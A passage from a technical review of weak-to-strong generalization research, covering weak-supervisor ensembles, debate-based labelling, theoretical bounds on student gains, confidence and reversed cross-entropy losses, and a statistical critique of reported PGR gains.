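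The weights seem to matter. When Agrawal and colleagues weighted five Qwen2.5-3B models equally, accuracy fell from 54.0% to 52.8% on ARC and from 81.3% to 76.0% on Quartz. With the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B, equal weights made little difference. Lang and colleagues can use a plain average because their four members differ only in which debates they read, so none is likely to be much worse than the others.

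Averaging of either kind fails when only one member knows the answer. Suppose eight people label pictures and each of them can recognise only an eighth of the categories. On any given picture, seven of them are guessing and will probably outvote the one who knows. Liu and Alahi (2024), in *Co-Supervised Learning*, tested a method for this case on image recognition. They trained up to eight weak supervisors on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, with each supervisor responsible for 125 categories. The method has four steps:

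1. Train the strong student on labels from one general supervisor.
2. For each image, find the specialist whose answer is closest to the student's, and use that specialist's label.
3. Discard labels that the student finds implausible.
4. Train the student again on what is left.

Repeating steps 2 to 4 with narrower specialists each time raised the PGR by more than 15 points over a single supervisor. If the right specialist had always labelled the image, each doubling of the number of specialists would have added more than 5 points to their combined accuracy. Letting the student choose the specialist achieved about two thirds of that gain. On DomainNet, which mixes photographs, sketches, paintings and other kinds of picture, six specialists raised the PGR by 14 to 17 points.

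Because the student picks its own supervisor, a mistake it already makes can lead it to the specialist whose labels match that mistake. Liu and Alahi tested the method only on images, and Lang and colleagues' weak models have no specialities to choose between. Human experts do have specialities, so the method may become more relevant if they replace the weak models.

### Which errors the student would have dropped anyway

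In several of these experiments, clearly better labels improved the student only slightly. One reason may be that the student averages out some labeling errors itself. Burns and colleagues found that a student easily recovers from random mistakes in its labels, because they follow no pattern it could learn. The errors that a weak model doesn't share with the others are partly of this kind, so an ensemble may be removing noise that the student could have ignored.

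The theory in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* predicts that a student improves on its supervisor when it matches the average of the supervisors that the same training process could have produced. In experiments on product reviews, larger students came closer to this average. If that holds generally, a large student would gain less from an explicit ensemble, which would fit with bagging no longer helping at GPT-2-XL.

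Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, apply this to choosing among several weak supervisors. They split each supervisor's error into a part that the student can represent, and so learns, and a part that it can't represent and filters out. In one of their examples, two groups of supervisors both have an average squared error of 5, but the student's error is 3 with one group and 6 with the other. So the most accurate group isn't always the best one to learn from, as the 13-layer result also suggested.

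They also give an exact condition for when one more supervisor helps. Take the best weighted mixture of the existing supervisors, and let the part of its error that the student learns have a standard deviation of 1. Let the same part of the new supervisor's error have standard deviation σ and correlation ρ with the mixture's. The new supervisor helps if and only if

ρ·σ < 1

A supervisor as good as the current mixture (σ = 1) helps unless its errors are identical to the mixture's. One with errors twice as large (σ = 2) helps if the correlation ρ between its errors and the mixture's is below 0.5. So a poor supervisor can be worth adding if it makes different mistakes from the mixture.

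This condition assumes the best possible weights. For a plain average of k existing members and one new one, the same algebra gives a stricter condition, σ² + 2k·ρ·σ < 2k + 1. With k = 4, σ = 2 and ρ = 0.4, the left side is 10.4 and the right side is 9, so adding this member to a plain average makes the labels worse, even though it would help with the right weights.

The weak labels alone aren't enough to find the best weights for the supervisors, however many unlabelled items there are. Li and Cai construct two cases in which the supervisors give identical labels but the best weights differ because the correct answers differ. Finding the weights requires some items with known answers. The number needed grows with the number of supervisors, not with the size of the student, so a small set may be enough.

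These results hold exactly only for squared error and for students that learn in a linear way, such as a simple layer trained on top of a frozen network. The experiments use synthetic data. The theory does not cover finetuning all of Qwen-14B, so these results are better used as a guide to what to measure.

### When another member is worth its cost

Each extra member of a debate ensemble requires generating up to 60,000 more samples per dataset and finetuning another weak model. An extra member of a finetune ensemble needs no new debates but adds almost no benefit. Training the student takes the same amount of compute however many models made its labels.

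Adding a member to a group of k removes (1 − r)·s / (k(k + 1)) of the variance. At r = 0.5, the second member removes 0.25s, the fourth 0.042s and the fifth 0.025s. Whatever r is, four members remove three quarters of the variance that averaging can remove, and six remove five sixths. Beyond four or five members, money is probably better spent on lowering r or s.

Two members are enough to estimate r, the correlation between their errors, using a few hundred held-back items with known answers. If r is near 0.9, even an unlimited number of members would remove only a tenth of the variance, so a different base model or a better weak model is a better use of resources. If r is near 0.5, a third and fourth member are probably worthwhile. Better labels don't always produce a better student, so it is also worth training a student on the two members' labels before adding more members.

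A single weak model may also get the benefit of four debates with less compute. Finetune ensembles helped little, which suggests that most of the useful variety comes from the transcripts and not from having four separately trained models. One weak model could train on one debate per item in the first half of the data, then read four debates per item in the second half and average its four answers. With 20,000 items, this takes 150,000 generations instead of 240,000, and one finetuning run instead of four. Sang and colleagues' 11 runs with background notes worked roughly this way, but nobody seems to have tried it with debates.

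Adding members only where the existing ones disagree would also save compute. When Kohli's nine judges all agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. When they disagreed, the majority was right only 63.1% of the time, so a third and fourth debate would help most on the disputed items. But this approach would not catch unanimous mistakes. Kohli's judges were wrong on 9.1% of the items they all agreed on, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would have been wrong on only about 0.02%.

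*Trust Functions* (2026) notes that methods with several supervisors often need repeated queries or complicated pipelines. Its method uses a single weak supervisor and estimates which of that supervisor's labels to trust before the student trains on them.

Adding people to the panel would cost far more than adding models, but people may be better value per vote. Kohli estimates that panels of human annotators provided the equivalent of 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes on the same three datasets, about twice as many as the nine models.

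## Training the strong model on the improved labels

The last step is ordinary finetuning. The strong student is given each question with its proposed answer, and training moves its prediction towards the averaged weak label. Some of those labels are wrong, and the data doesn't indicate which. The student can still become more accurate than its labels, depending on which mistakes they contain.

### How a student can beat its teacher

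Let p be the weak label for one item, meaning the probability it gives to "correct", and let q be the student's own probability. The cross-entropy loss from the electromagnet example, where p was 0.78, is

L = −[p × ln q + (1 − p) × ln(1 − q)]

The slope of L with respect to the student's log-odds, ln(q / (1 − q)), is q − p. Training on a label therefore moves q towards p, in proportion to the gap between them, whether or not the label is right.

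A student that could fit each item separately would copy every label, but in practice it uses the same weights for all items, so the effects of conflicting labels partly average out. Suppose ten items look alike to the student and the proposed answer is correct in all of them. The supervisor gives seven of them 0.9 and the other three 0.2. If the student assigns all ten the same probability q, the best value is the mean, 0.69, so it answers "correct" for all ten, while its supervisor was right on seven. Now suppose the three mislabeled items share a feature the student can detect, such as a mention of iron. The student can then fit 0.2 to those three and 0.9 to the rest, which reproduces all three mistakes.

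### Measuring the gain by disagreement

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, turned this intuition into a theorem. They call the student's remaining disagreement with its weak labels the misfit. Write d(a, b) for the average squared difference between two sets of predictions. Then

d(student, truth) ≤ d(weak, truth) − d(student, weak)

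If the weak model's error is 0.10 and the misfit is 0.04, the student's error is at most 0.06. The theorem needs four assumptions:

- The task is to predict a number, and the loss is squared error.
- The set of functions that the student can learn is convex, so a weighted average of any two of them is also in the set. This holds when training changes only a final linear layer.
- The true function is in that set.
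- The student finds the function in the set that fits the weak labels best, over all possible data.

The proof is geometric. The student is the point in the set closest to the weak model. Moving the student slightly towards the truth keeps it inside the set, so the move can't bring it closer to the weak model. The angle at the student between the weak model and the truth is therefore at least 90 degrees, and Pythagoras's theorem gives the inequality.

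A second version of the theorem drops the last two assumptions but adds error terms. One of these terms shrinks with the fourth root of the number of items, so halving it takes 16 times as much data.

In experiments on synthetic data, molecular properties, essay scores and French reviews, the gain was close to the misfit. Charikar and colleagues also used the bound to choose among students trained by different weak models. The student with the smallest bound performed best on two of three molecule datasets. Some of the bounds were negative, which is impossible for a squared error, so the extra terms were not small in those cases. Computing the bound also requires the weak model's true error, which nobody would know when supervising a superhuman model.

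A student's disagreement with its supervisor, called misfit, indicates a gain in accuracy only if the student is the better model. When Charikar and colleagues swapped the two models' roles, the misfit measured how much accuracy the student lost.

The debate study doesn't meet the assumptions of Charikar and colleagues' result, because it uses yes/no labels and finetunes all of Qwen-14B. They point out that disagreement between the student and its supervisor always moves the student towards the truth in their setting, but that in classification the kind of disagreement may matter. A later paper, *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extends the result to cross-entropy and relaxes the convexity requirement by considering mixtures of k strong models, with an error term that shrinks to zero as k grows. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance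 Decomposition* removes the convexity requirement, but its result applies to averages over many possible training runs.

### Correcting labels and filling gaps

*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Hunter Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) offers a second theory, which starts from the data. Hunter Lang is not the Hao Lang who led the debate study. In this theory, the supervisor labels some items, occasionally wrongly, and abstains on the rest. The student can improve on the supervisor by correcting wrong labels and giving good answers on the unlabeled items.

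One example is a crude rule that labels a film review positive if "incredible" appears more often than "horrible", labels it negative if the reverse is true, and otherwise leaves it unlabelled. A student that only counts words can reproduce this rule exactly by putting all its weight on those two words, and then it learns nothing more. A linear classifier on top of a pretrained sentence model can't reproduce the rule exactly, so it learns something closer to the review's sentiment.

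The theory assumes that the student is robust, meaning that it usually gives a review and its paraphrases the same answer. It also assumes "expansion", which roughly means that wrongly labelled reviews have plenty of correctly labelled neighbors. A number c measures this. If a group contains half of the correctly labelled reviews, its neighbors must include at least c × 50% of the wrongly labelled ones. For a perfectly robust student and a supervisor with error rate a, the bound is

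true error ≤ disagreement with the weak labels + a × (1 − 1.5c)

Among negative reviews, the rule was wrong 11% of the time and c was 0.85. The student disagreed with the rule on 12% of these reviews, so by the formula the student's true error is at most 9%. A tighter version lowers this bound to 5%, and the measured error was 4%. Among positive reviews, the rule was wrong 33% of the time and c was only 0.50. The student was wrong on 35% and corrected nothing. On reviews that the rule left unlabelled, the student's error rate was 16% for negative reviews and 29% for positive ones.

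Disagreement lowers Charikar and colleagues' bound and raises this one, but the two don't conflict. Both theories assume a student that fits its labels as well as it can, and the gain comes from label mistakes that the student can't fit without also getting other items wrong.

In the debate procedure, the weak models label every item in the second half, so only the correction mechanism applies during training. An averaged label of 0.5 differs from an abstention because, by the slope above, it pulls a confident student back towards 0.5 even if the student is right.

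Several other papers look for the source of the gain in simpler models:

- *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (2024) attributes it to items that contain both an easy pattern, which the weak model can use, and a hard one, which only the student can use. The weak model labels these items correctly, and the student learns the hard pattern from them.
- Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, find a similar effect, in which the student picks up easy features from its teacher and relies on its pretraining for hard ones. They also prove that a student can compensate for a teacher that fitted its own data too closely.
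- Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, show that in favorable cases the student's error scales as the square of the teacher's. Halving the supervisor's error would then cut the student's to a quarter, which would make methods like debate very worthwhile. They also identify conditions with no improvement at all.

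The quadratic result applies to two-layer networks on idealised data. In the debate study, a supervisor with 10.0% error on SciQ produced a student with 8.5% error, far above the 1% that squaring the supervisor's error would give.

### Letting the student trust itself

If a strong student is often right when it disagrees with its labels, training could give its own verdict some weight. The auxiliary confidence loss of Burns and colleagues does this by changing the target. Let h be 1 if the student's probability q is above a threshold t, and 0 otherwise. The target and loss are

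p′ = (1 − α) × p + α × h

L = −[p′ × ln q + (1 − p′) × ln(1 − q)]

The weight α is usually 0.5. For the electromagnet item with only the unlucky transcript, p = 0.41. If the student is at 0.8, then h = 1 and p′ = 0.705, so the target now favors the right answer. But the loss also moves the target toward the student's answer when the student is wrong. If the label is 0.78 and the student is at 0.2, the target drops to 0.39 and favors the wrong answer.

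Cui and colleagues gradually increase the weight on the student's verdict from zero. This is sensible because a new classification head gives every item 0.5, so the first verdicts carry little information.

Burns and colleagues reported large gains from this loss when the capability gap was widest, but with small students it did slightly worse than plain finetuning. Lang and colleagues got almost no benefit from it. On SciQ, the PGR was 0.41 with the loss and 0.44 without it, and accuracy was 91.4% and 91.5%. They suggest that the gap between their 7B and 14B models was too small.

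Results from *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, by the same three researchers, support this explanation. The table shows how many points of accuracy the confidence loss added to the same Qwen-14B student with each supervisor.

| Supervisor | Its accuracy on SciQ | SciQ | BoolQ | CosmosQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 64.7% | +4.3 | −3.7 | +1.4 |
| Qwen-1.8B | 83.8% | +1.4 | +1.7 | 0.0 |
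| Qwen-7B | 90.0% | −0.1 | +0.2 | −0.3 |

The effect shrinks as the supervisor improves. With yes/no labels, whenever the student and supervisor disagree, exactly one of them is right. On SciQ, the plainly finetuned student was 1.5 points more accurate than its Qwen-7B supervisor. If they disagreed on 6% of items (a made-up figure for illustration), the student was right on 3.75% of all items and the supervisor on 2.25%, so siding with the student would introduce three errors for every five it corrected. With GPT-2 as the supervisor, the student's lead was 13.2 points. If they disagreed on 25% of items, the student was right in about three-quarters of those disagreements.

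On BoolQ with GPT-2, the loss lowered the student's accuracy from 65.9% to 62.2%, below its supervisor's 64.9%. The student had learned little about the task, and the loss presumably reinforced its mistakes.

*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* tries to avoid this by training Qwen-14B to predict whether it knows the answer to a question. When the predicted probability is above 0.8, training uses the model's own answer. Otherwise, it uses a smoothed version of the weak label. With Qwen-1.8B as supervisor, the PGR on SciQ was 0.71, compared with 0.59 for the confidence loss. With GPT-2 as supervisor, the PGR on BoolQ stayed positive, at 0.15. Training the predictor requires questions with known answers from another dataset.

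Another option is to reverse the cross-entropy, so that the student's probabilities weight the logarithms of the label's:

L = −[q × ln p + (1 − q) × ln(1 − p)]

Reversed cross-entropy trains the student toward the answer the weak label favors, without copying the label's uncertainty. If the label gives an answer probability p = 0.78, the loss is smallest when the student gives it probability q = 1. Labels near 0.5 have little effect on the student. *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (2025) reports that reversed cross-entropy consistently beat standard cross-entropy on a dataset about harmless responses, using GPT-2 models. Adding the confidence loss there helped only slightly.

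Lang and colleagues tried the confidence loss only on labels made without debates. Debate improves the supervisor, which narrows the gap between it and the student and leaves less for the loss to correct.

### Learning the supervisor's mistakes

Training for too long can undo the student's gain. Burns and colleagues observed this even within a single pass through the data. When the capability gap was large, accuracy often rose at first and then fell as the student began to fit its supervisor's errors. Stopping when accuracy against the correct answers peaked would have raised the PGR on language tasks by about 15 percentage points, or about five with the confidence loss. That isn't a usable method, because it relies on answers that the supervisor is supposed to lack.

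Larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's errors, although they had more capacity to copy them. This is a mild concern for a student only twice the size of its supervisor, which may copy more. But when the gap between student and supervisor was small, accuracy usually kept rising throughout training, so the two epochs that Lang and colleagues used may do no harm.

The number of weak labels matters as well. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) analyses linear regression in which both models learn in the same way and train to completion. In this setting, the student beats its teacher only if the number of weak labels is intermediate. With too few it can't find the signal, and with too many it also learns the teacher's noise. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) finds that small image-style networks with plenty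 of data correct their labels early in training but can get worse if training continues.

Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, remove doubtful labels instead of stopping early. They worked on two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K (school level) and the harder MATH. Their method has two stages:

1. The weak model answers each question ten times, reasoning step by step. Its most common answer becomes the label, and the share of the ten attempts that agree is its confidence. Questions below a threshold are set aside, and the strong model trains on the rest.
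2. The newly trained strong model answers the questions that were set aside, again several times each. Its confident answers join the first batch, and a fresh copy of the strong model trains on the combined set.

The table gives the student's accuracy in per cent, with the PGR in brackets. Llama 3 8B supervised Llama 3 70B, and DeepSeek 7B supervised DeepSeek 67B.

| Models and task | All weak labels | Stage 1 | Stage 2 |
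|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, GSM8K | 75.2 (0.07) | 80.3 (0.99) | 81.5 (1.21) |
| Llama 3, MATH | 27.2 (0.36) | 34.4 (1.13) | 35.2 (1.21) |
| DeepSeek, GSM8K | 62.4 (0.51) | 71.1 (0.83) | 72.9 (0.90) |
| DeepSeek, MATH | 16.8 (0.66) | 21.2 (1.20) | 21.8 (1.27) |

(For Llama 3 on MATH, the paper's text gives lower accuracies in two places. The values here match its PGRs.)

Most of the gain came from the first stage. The second stage repairs a side effect of selecting confident answers, which tend to belong to easy questions. As the confidence threshold rose to 100%, the average difficulty of the selected questions fell from 3.48 to 2.66 on a five-level scale, and the share on counting and probability fell from 10.8% to 4.3%. The strong model's answers restored some of the harder questions, but when Shi and colleagues added those answers without filtering them, the second stage brought no gain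 or made results worse.

Five of the eight filtered results have a PGR above 1, meaning that the student beat the model trained on correct answers. That model was therefore not a true ceiling, perhaps because the weak model's worked solutions were better training material than the reference ones. The size of the gain also depends on the threshold. For DeepSeek on MATH, the first-stage PGR was 1.20 with a threshold of 30% and 0.76 with 50%. Shi and colleagues report results for the best settings, and finding those settings requires known answers. On a larger test of 5,000 MATH questions, the best second-stage result from the table fell from 1.27 to 1.07.

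The level of agreement among a debate ensemble's four members could serve as a similar confidence score with no extra computation. Lang and colleagues instead keep every item. But the second stage would add the student's own opinions to its training data, and the debate procedure may already include too many of the student's opinions.

### When the student's own model wrote the arguments

Because Qwen-14B writes the debates and then learns from the resulting labels, some of its own mistakes may come back to it as labels.

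Suppose Qwen-14B wrongly believes that the Earth's distance from the sun causes the seasons, and this is the proposed answer to a question. Debater A defends it fluently. Debater B has to object, but its objection is unconvincing because it doesn't know the real cause, the tilt of the Earth's axis. A Qwen-7B supervisor that would have rejected the answer on its own might now accept it. The student, which is the same model as the debaters, then receives a label that confirms its own false belief. A supervisor working alone might instead have made a mistake that the student didn't share and could have overridden.

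The inequality of Charikar and colleagues bounds the student's error by the weak error minus the misfit, which gives a rough idea of how a lower misfit can offset better labels. Suppose that without transcripts the weak error is 0.10 and the misfit 0.03, so the student's error is at most 0.07. If transcripts lower the weak error to 0.08 but also lower the misfit to 0.01, the bound is still 0.07 even though the labels have improved.

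Agreement between two models is also weaker evidence that they are right when one has read the other's arguments than when they answer independently, because the agreement may only show that the arguments were persuasive.

The effect can't have dominated in the debate study, because debate labels never produced a worse student than plain weak labels. But it may partly explain why a single debate per item added so little.

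### Similar models make poorer teachers

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how the similarity of two models affects weak-to-strong training. Two accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right, so raw agreement is misleading. Their measure, called CAPA, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

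Observed agreement is the probability that the two models would give the same answer if each sampled its answer from its own probabilities, averaged over the questions. Expected agreement is the agreement that two independent models with the same accuracies would reach. For yes/no questions, it is m₁ × m₂ + (1 − m₁) × (1 − m₂), where m₁ and m₂ are the average probabilities the two models give to the correct answer. A κ of 0 means the models agree no more than independent ones would, and a κ of 1 means they always agree.

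Goel and colleagues paired four weak models of one to three billion parameters with three strong ones of seven to nine billion, on 15 language tasks. They measured κ for each pair, then trained the strong model with the confidence loss. The less similar the two models were, the more the strong model gained, with a correlation of −0.85. Much of this reflects differences in accuracy between the models, and controlling for those differences reduced the correlation to −0.35, which is statistically significant but modest. Goel and colleagues caution that they haven't shown that lower similarity causes larger gains, because nobody knows how to make a model less similar to another without also making it worse.

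The strong models averaged 75.1% before training, and gained 7.4 points from training on weak labels and 11.2 from training on correct answers. On test questions that the weak supervisor got wrong and the strong model trained on correct answers got right, the student trained on weak labels was right 71.9% of the time. When the supervisor was right and the model trained on correct answers was wrong, the student was right 42.2% of the time. So a weak supervisor draws out what the student already knows and also passes on some knowledge the student lacks. A supervisor that repeats the student's own arguments would have less of that knowledge to pass on.

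Nine judge models all gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after controlling for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of answers from Llama-3.1-70B, the more accurate model. This bias could affect judging in the debate study, where the judge and debaters all come from the Qwen family. Across 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, so choosing a debater from another developer may help less as models improve.

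### A test for shared mistakes

Lang and colleagues' set-up could show whether transcripts make the supervisor's mistakes more like the student's. The test needs about 1,000 items with known answers, held back from the first half of the data. (With a 90% accurate supervisor, 300 items would contain only about 30 mistakes, too few to compare.)

1. Have both sets of weak models label the held-back items.
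2. Ask the original Qwen-14B directly whether each proposed answer is correct, with no debate.
3. Count each supervisor's mistakes, and how many of them Qwen-14B also makes.
4. Train a student on each set of labels, and compare the two students on the items that each supervisor got wrong.

With invented numbers, and Qwen-14B wrong on 80 of the 1,000 items, the result might look like this.

| | Without transcripts | With transcripts |
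|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's mistakes | 100 | 80 |
| Also made by Qwen-14B | 30 | 50 |
| Not made by Qwen-14B | 70 | 30 |
| κ between supervisor and Qwen-14B | 0.27 | 0.59 |

In this example, the transcripts make the labels more accurate but also remove most of the mistakes that the student could have corrected. If the student corrected every mistake it didn't share, it would still make 30 errors without the transcripts and 50 with them. If the number of shared mistakes stayed near 30 or fell, the debates would add information without making the student much less accurate.

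Running the same test with transcripts from a model of similar strength but a different family would separate the effect of debate from the effect of the student's own beliefs. This would require one more set of debates. If the outside debaters lowered κ and produced a better student, using them would also fix the problem.

### Weak models as critics

*Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) reverses the roles by having the weak model critique the strong model's answer, which the strong model then revises. The critique only has to point the revision in a useful direction, for instance by noting that the answer ignores a condition in the question, so the weak model never has to choose the right answer.

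They first tested this without any training, using Phi-4-mini (3.8 billion parameters) as the critic for Phi-4 (14 billion). Phi-4's accuracy rose from 61.6% to 72.1% on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, and from 50.5% to 52.0% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. On 60 competition mathematics problems, Qwen3-1.7B, which solved 40% by itself, raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 71.7% to 75.0%, a difference of two problems.

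The experiments don't include a strong model that revises without a critique, so part of the gain may come from having a second attempt. On IFEval, much of it probably does. When a question counted as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeded, the strong model scored 77.8% alone, 90.8% with critiques, and 88.0% with critiques chosen because they had earlier turned a right answer into a wrong one. On GPQA Diamond, such critiques removed the gain.

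The strong model writes eight answers to each question, the weak model criticises each one, and the strong model revises them. The method keeps a critique only if it is relevant and the revised answer is correct. The strong model then trains to match, without seeing the critique, the word-by-word probabilities it would produce if it saw the critique. After each round, it writes new answers and receives new critiques. Average accuracy on IFEval rose from 61.6% to a peak of 68.7%. On 121 GPQA questions, it rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7%, but fell to 39.3% by the last round.

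The filter is the main obstacle to using this method on superhuman models, because it requires someone who knows whether the revised answer is correct. Without it, the strong model would decide which criticism to accept, and any of its errors that the critic also missed would remain. Jin and colleagues also don't report a student trained on the same weak model's labels, so their results can't show whether critiques are better than labels. A direct comparison could use Qwen-7B for both jobs on the same questions, labelling after a debate in one run and criticising in the other, with the same number of known answers available in each run.

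## Measuring whether it worked

Lang and colleagues judge their procedure by the strong student's accuracy on test questions and by the PGR calculated from it. The table gives their main results, with accuracy in per cent. The plain student learned from a single weak model that read no debates.

| Dataset | Weak supervisor | Plain student | Debate student | Strong ceiling | PGR, plain | PGR, debate |
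|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 90.0 | 91.5 | 92.6 | 93.4 | 0.44 | 0.76 |
| BoolQ | 86.0 | 88.0 | 88.7 | 89.9 | 0.51 | 0.69 |
| CosmosQA | 87.5 | 88.2 | 88.8 | 89.8 | 0.30 | 0.57 |
| AnthropicHH | 48.8 | 49.5 | 50.2 | 50.8 | 0.35 | 0.70 |

For SciQ, the calculation is

PGR = (92.6 − 90.0) / (93.4 − 90.0) = 2.6 / 3.4 = 0.76

The student's error rate on SciQ fell from 8.5% to 7.4%, so it avoided about one mistake in eight. It avoided about one in 17 on BoolQ and about one in 20 on CosmosQA. These reductions are smaller than a reader might expect after seeing the increase from 0.44 to 0.76.

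### A ratio with a small denominator

The gap between the weak supervisor and the ceiling is only 2.0 to 3.9 points, so a one-point change in the student's accuracy moves the PGR by 0.26 to 0.50. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, where GPT-2 supervised the same Qwen-14B on SciQ, the gap was 28.7 points, so a one-point change moved the PGR by 0.03.

Small differences in accuracy that probably mean nothing can therefore look important in PGR. On CosmosQA, adding the confidence loss to plain finetuning lowered the student's accuracy from 88.2% to 87.9% and its PGR from 0.30 to 0.17. Rounding adds uncertainty too, because Lang and colleagues give accuracies to one decimal place. With unrounded accuracies, the debate student's PGR of 0.57 on CosmosQA could be anywhere from 0.52 to 0.61.

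*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) uses a similar ratio to score methods for reading a model's knowledge from its internal state. According to its appendix, the values can be noisy and can become arbitrarily large when the floor and the ceiling are close. To avoid averaging many unstable ratios, the paper averages the scores first and then takes the ratio. The plotting code released by Burns and colleagues leaves out any pair in which the weak model beats the strong one, but it has no rule for a tiny positive gap.

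### Better labels or better generalization

Burns and colleagues designed the PGR to compare training methods under a fixed supervisor, but debate changes the supervisor. Lang and colleagues use the plain weak model's accuracy as the baseline for every student, so a higher PGR could mean that the labels became more accurate, that the student exceeded the accuracy of its labels by more, or both.

We can't separate the effects without knowing how accurate the weak models that read the debates were, which Lang and colleagues don't report. The table shows what the SciQ result would mean for three made-up values of that accuracy. The last column compares the student with the supervisor that actually made its labels.

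| Debate supervisor's accuracy (invented) | Student | PGR from that supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| 91.0 | 92.6 | 1.6 / 2.4 = 0.67 |
| 92.0 | 92.6 | 0.6 / 1.4 = 0.43 |
| 92.8 | 92.6 | −0.2 / 0.6 = −0.33 |

If the weak models' labels were 92.0% accurate after the debates, the student would generalize about as well as the plain student did (0.44), and better labels would explain the whole gain. If they were 91.0% accurate, the debates would also have made the labels easier to learn from. If they were 92.8% accurate, the student would be worse than its supervisor, and anyone able to run the debates would do better to use the weak models' answers directly.

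Measuring this accuracy requires extra generations because the weak models need debates for the test questions too. With 1,000 questions, four debates per question and three turns per debate, that is 12,000 generations, less than a tenth of what the SciQ training data needed.

Cui and colleagues also trained a student on several weak models' labels, but they calculated a separate PGR with each weak model as the floor and averaged the results. PGRs from the two papers are therefore not comparable, even on the same dataset.

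### Recovering a gap between guesses

On AnthropicHH, every score is between 48.8% and 50.8%, and random guessing would score 50%. Even the strong ceiling is only 0.8 points above chance.

The AnthropicHH result is not evidence for or against debate, even though the debate student's PGR of 0.70 is twice the plain student's 0.35. Random guessing would give a PGR of (50.0 − 48.8) / 2.0 = 0.60, well above the plain student's and not far below the debate student's. Reversing all of the weak supervisor's answers would give 51.2% accuracy, which is better than the ceiling, and a PGR of 1.2.

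Kenton and colleagues score the judge in their debate-training experiments with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which makes this kind of problem obvious. It is 1 for perfect verdicts and 0 for guesses. For balanced verdicts on balanced items, it equals twice the accuracy minus one, which gives about 0.87 for the strong ceiling on SciQ and 0.02 for the one on AnthropicHH.

The AnthropicHH task is close to impossible because the model never sees the competing response. Burns and colleagues did not include it among their 22 language datasets. In their own preference task, the model scores both responses and predicts from the difference. Anyone testing debate on preferences should score both responses too, and first check that the strong ceiling is well above 50%. Lang, Huang and Li dropped AnthropicHH from their follow-up, *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, and kept the other three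 datasets.

### How many questions are behind each gain

SciQ has 1,000 test questions, according to TensorFlow's dataset catalogue. Lang and colleagues' description implies two items per question, or 2,000 in all, while the released code makes one. The scores fit the code better. In its two main results tables, *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* gives SciQ accuracies for 17 different models to two decimal places, and all of them are multiples of 0.1, as they must be with 1,000 items. With 2,000 items, about half should have ended in 5. (Three scores from a side experiment fit neither size.)

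The gain of 1.1 points on SciQ is therefore 11 questions. A score p on n questions has a standard error of

√(p × (1 − p) / n)

which for 92.6% on 1,000 questions is 0.83 points. The plain student's score has a standard error of 0.88. If the two scores were independent, the standard error of their difference would be √(0.83² + 0.88²) = 1.2 points, slightly more than the gain. The table repeats this for the other datasets, assuming that Lang and colleagues used the test portions that the released code loads.

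| Dataset | Test items | Gain over plain student (points) | Gain in items | Standard error of the difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 1,000 | 1.1 | 11 | 1.2 |
| BoolQ | 3,270 | 0.7 | 23 | 0.8 |
| CosmosQA | 2,985 | 0.6 | 18 | 0.8 |
| AnthropicHH | 8,550 | 0.7 | 60 | 0.8 |

Every gain is smaller than its standard error, and the usual threshold for significance is about two standard errors. The PGR is therefore uncertain too. If the three scores used to compute the PGR of 0.76 on SciQ were independent, its standard error would be about 0.3.

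A test set that could reliably detect a difference d between two accuracies p₁ and p₂ needs about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / d²

items for each model. The constant 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% threshold. For 91.5% against 92.5%, this is

7.85 × (0.0778 + 0.0694) / 0.0001 ≈ 11,600

or roughly 12,000 items. With 1,000 items, the smallest difference that such a test would reliably detect is about three points, which is nearly the whole distance from the weak supervisor to the ceiling on SciQ.

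This is too pessimistic in one respect, because the two students answered the same questions and their scores are therefore not independent. A paired test counts only the questions on which exactly one student was right. Let m be the number of these. The debate student was right on 11 more of them than the plain student, and the difference is significant if 11 / √m is above 1.96, so m can be at most 31. The plain student made 85 mistakes and the debate student 74, so they would have to miss at least 64 of the same questions. If they both missed only 42 of the same questions, m would be 75 and the result would be well short of significant.

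Pooling SciQ, BoolQ and CosmosQA helps more. Across these 7,255 items, the debate student got about 52 more right than the other student. That difference would be significant in a paired test if exactly one student was right on fewer than about 700 items. This would require the other student to make more than about 58% of the debate student's mistakes too, which is quite plausible for two copies of one model trained on the same questions. So the gain may well be larger than the random choice of test questions would produce. Lang and colleagues could check this from saved predictions without training any new models.

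### Noise from training, and from choosing settings

A paired test doesn't cover variation between training runs. Lang and colleagues would have got a different score on the same questions if they had finetuned the same model with another random seed. The margins Cui and colleagues report for SciQ run from 0.2 to 0.9 points of accuracy with plain finetuning and reach 1.3 with the confidence loss. In their experiment, the supervisor and ceiling were about 20 points apart, so a margin of 0.9 points equals 0.04 of PGR. In the debate study, where the gap was smaller, it would equal 0.26.

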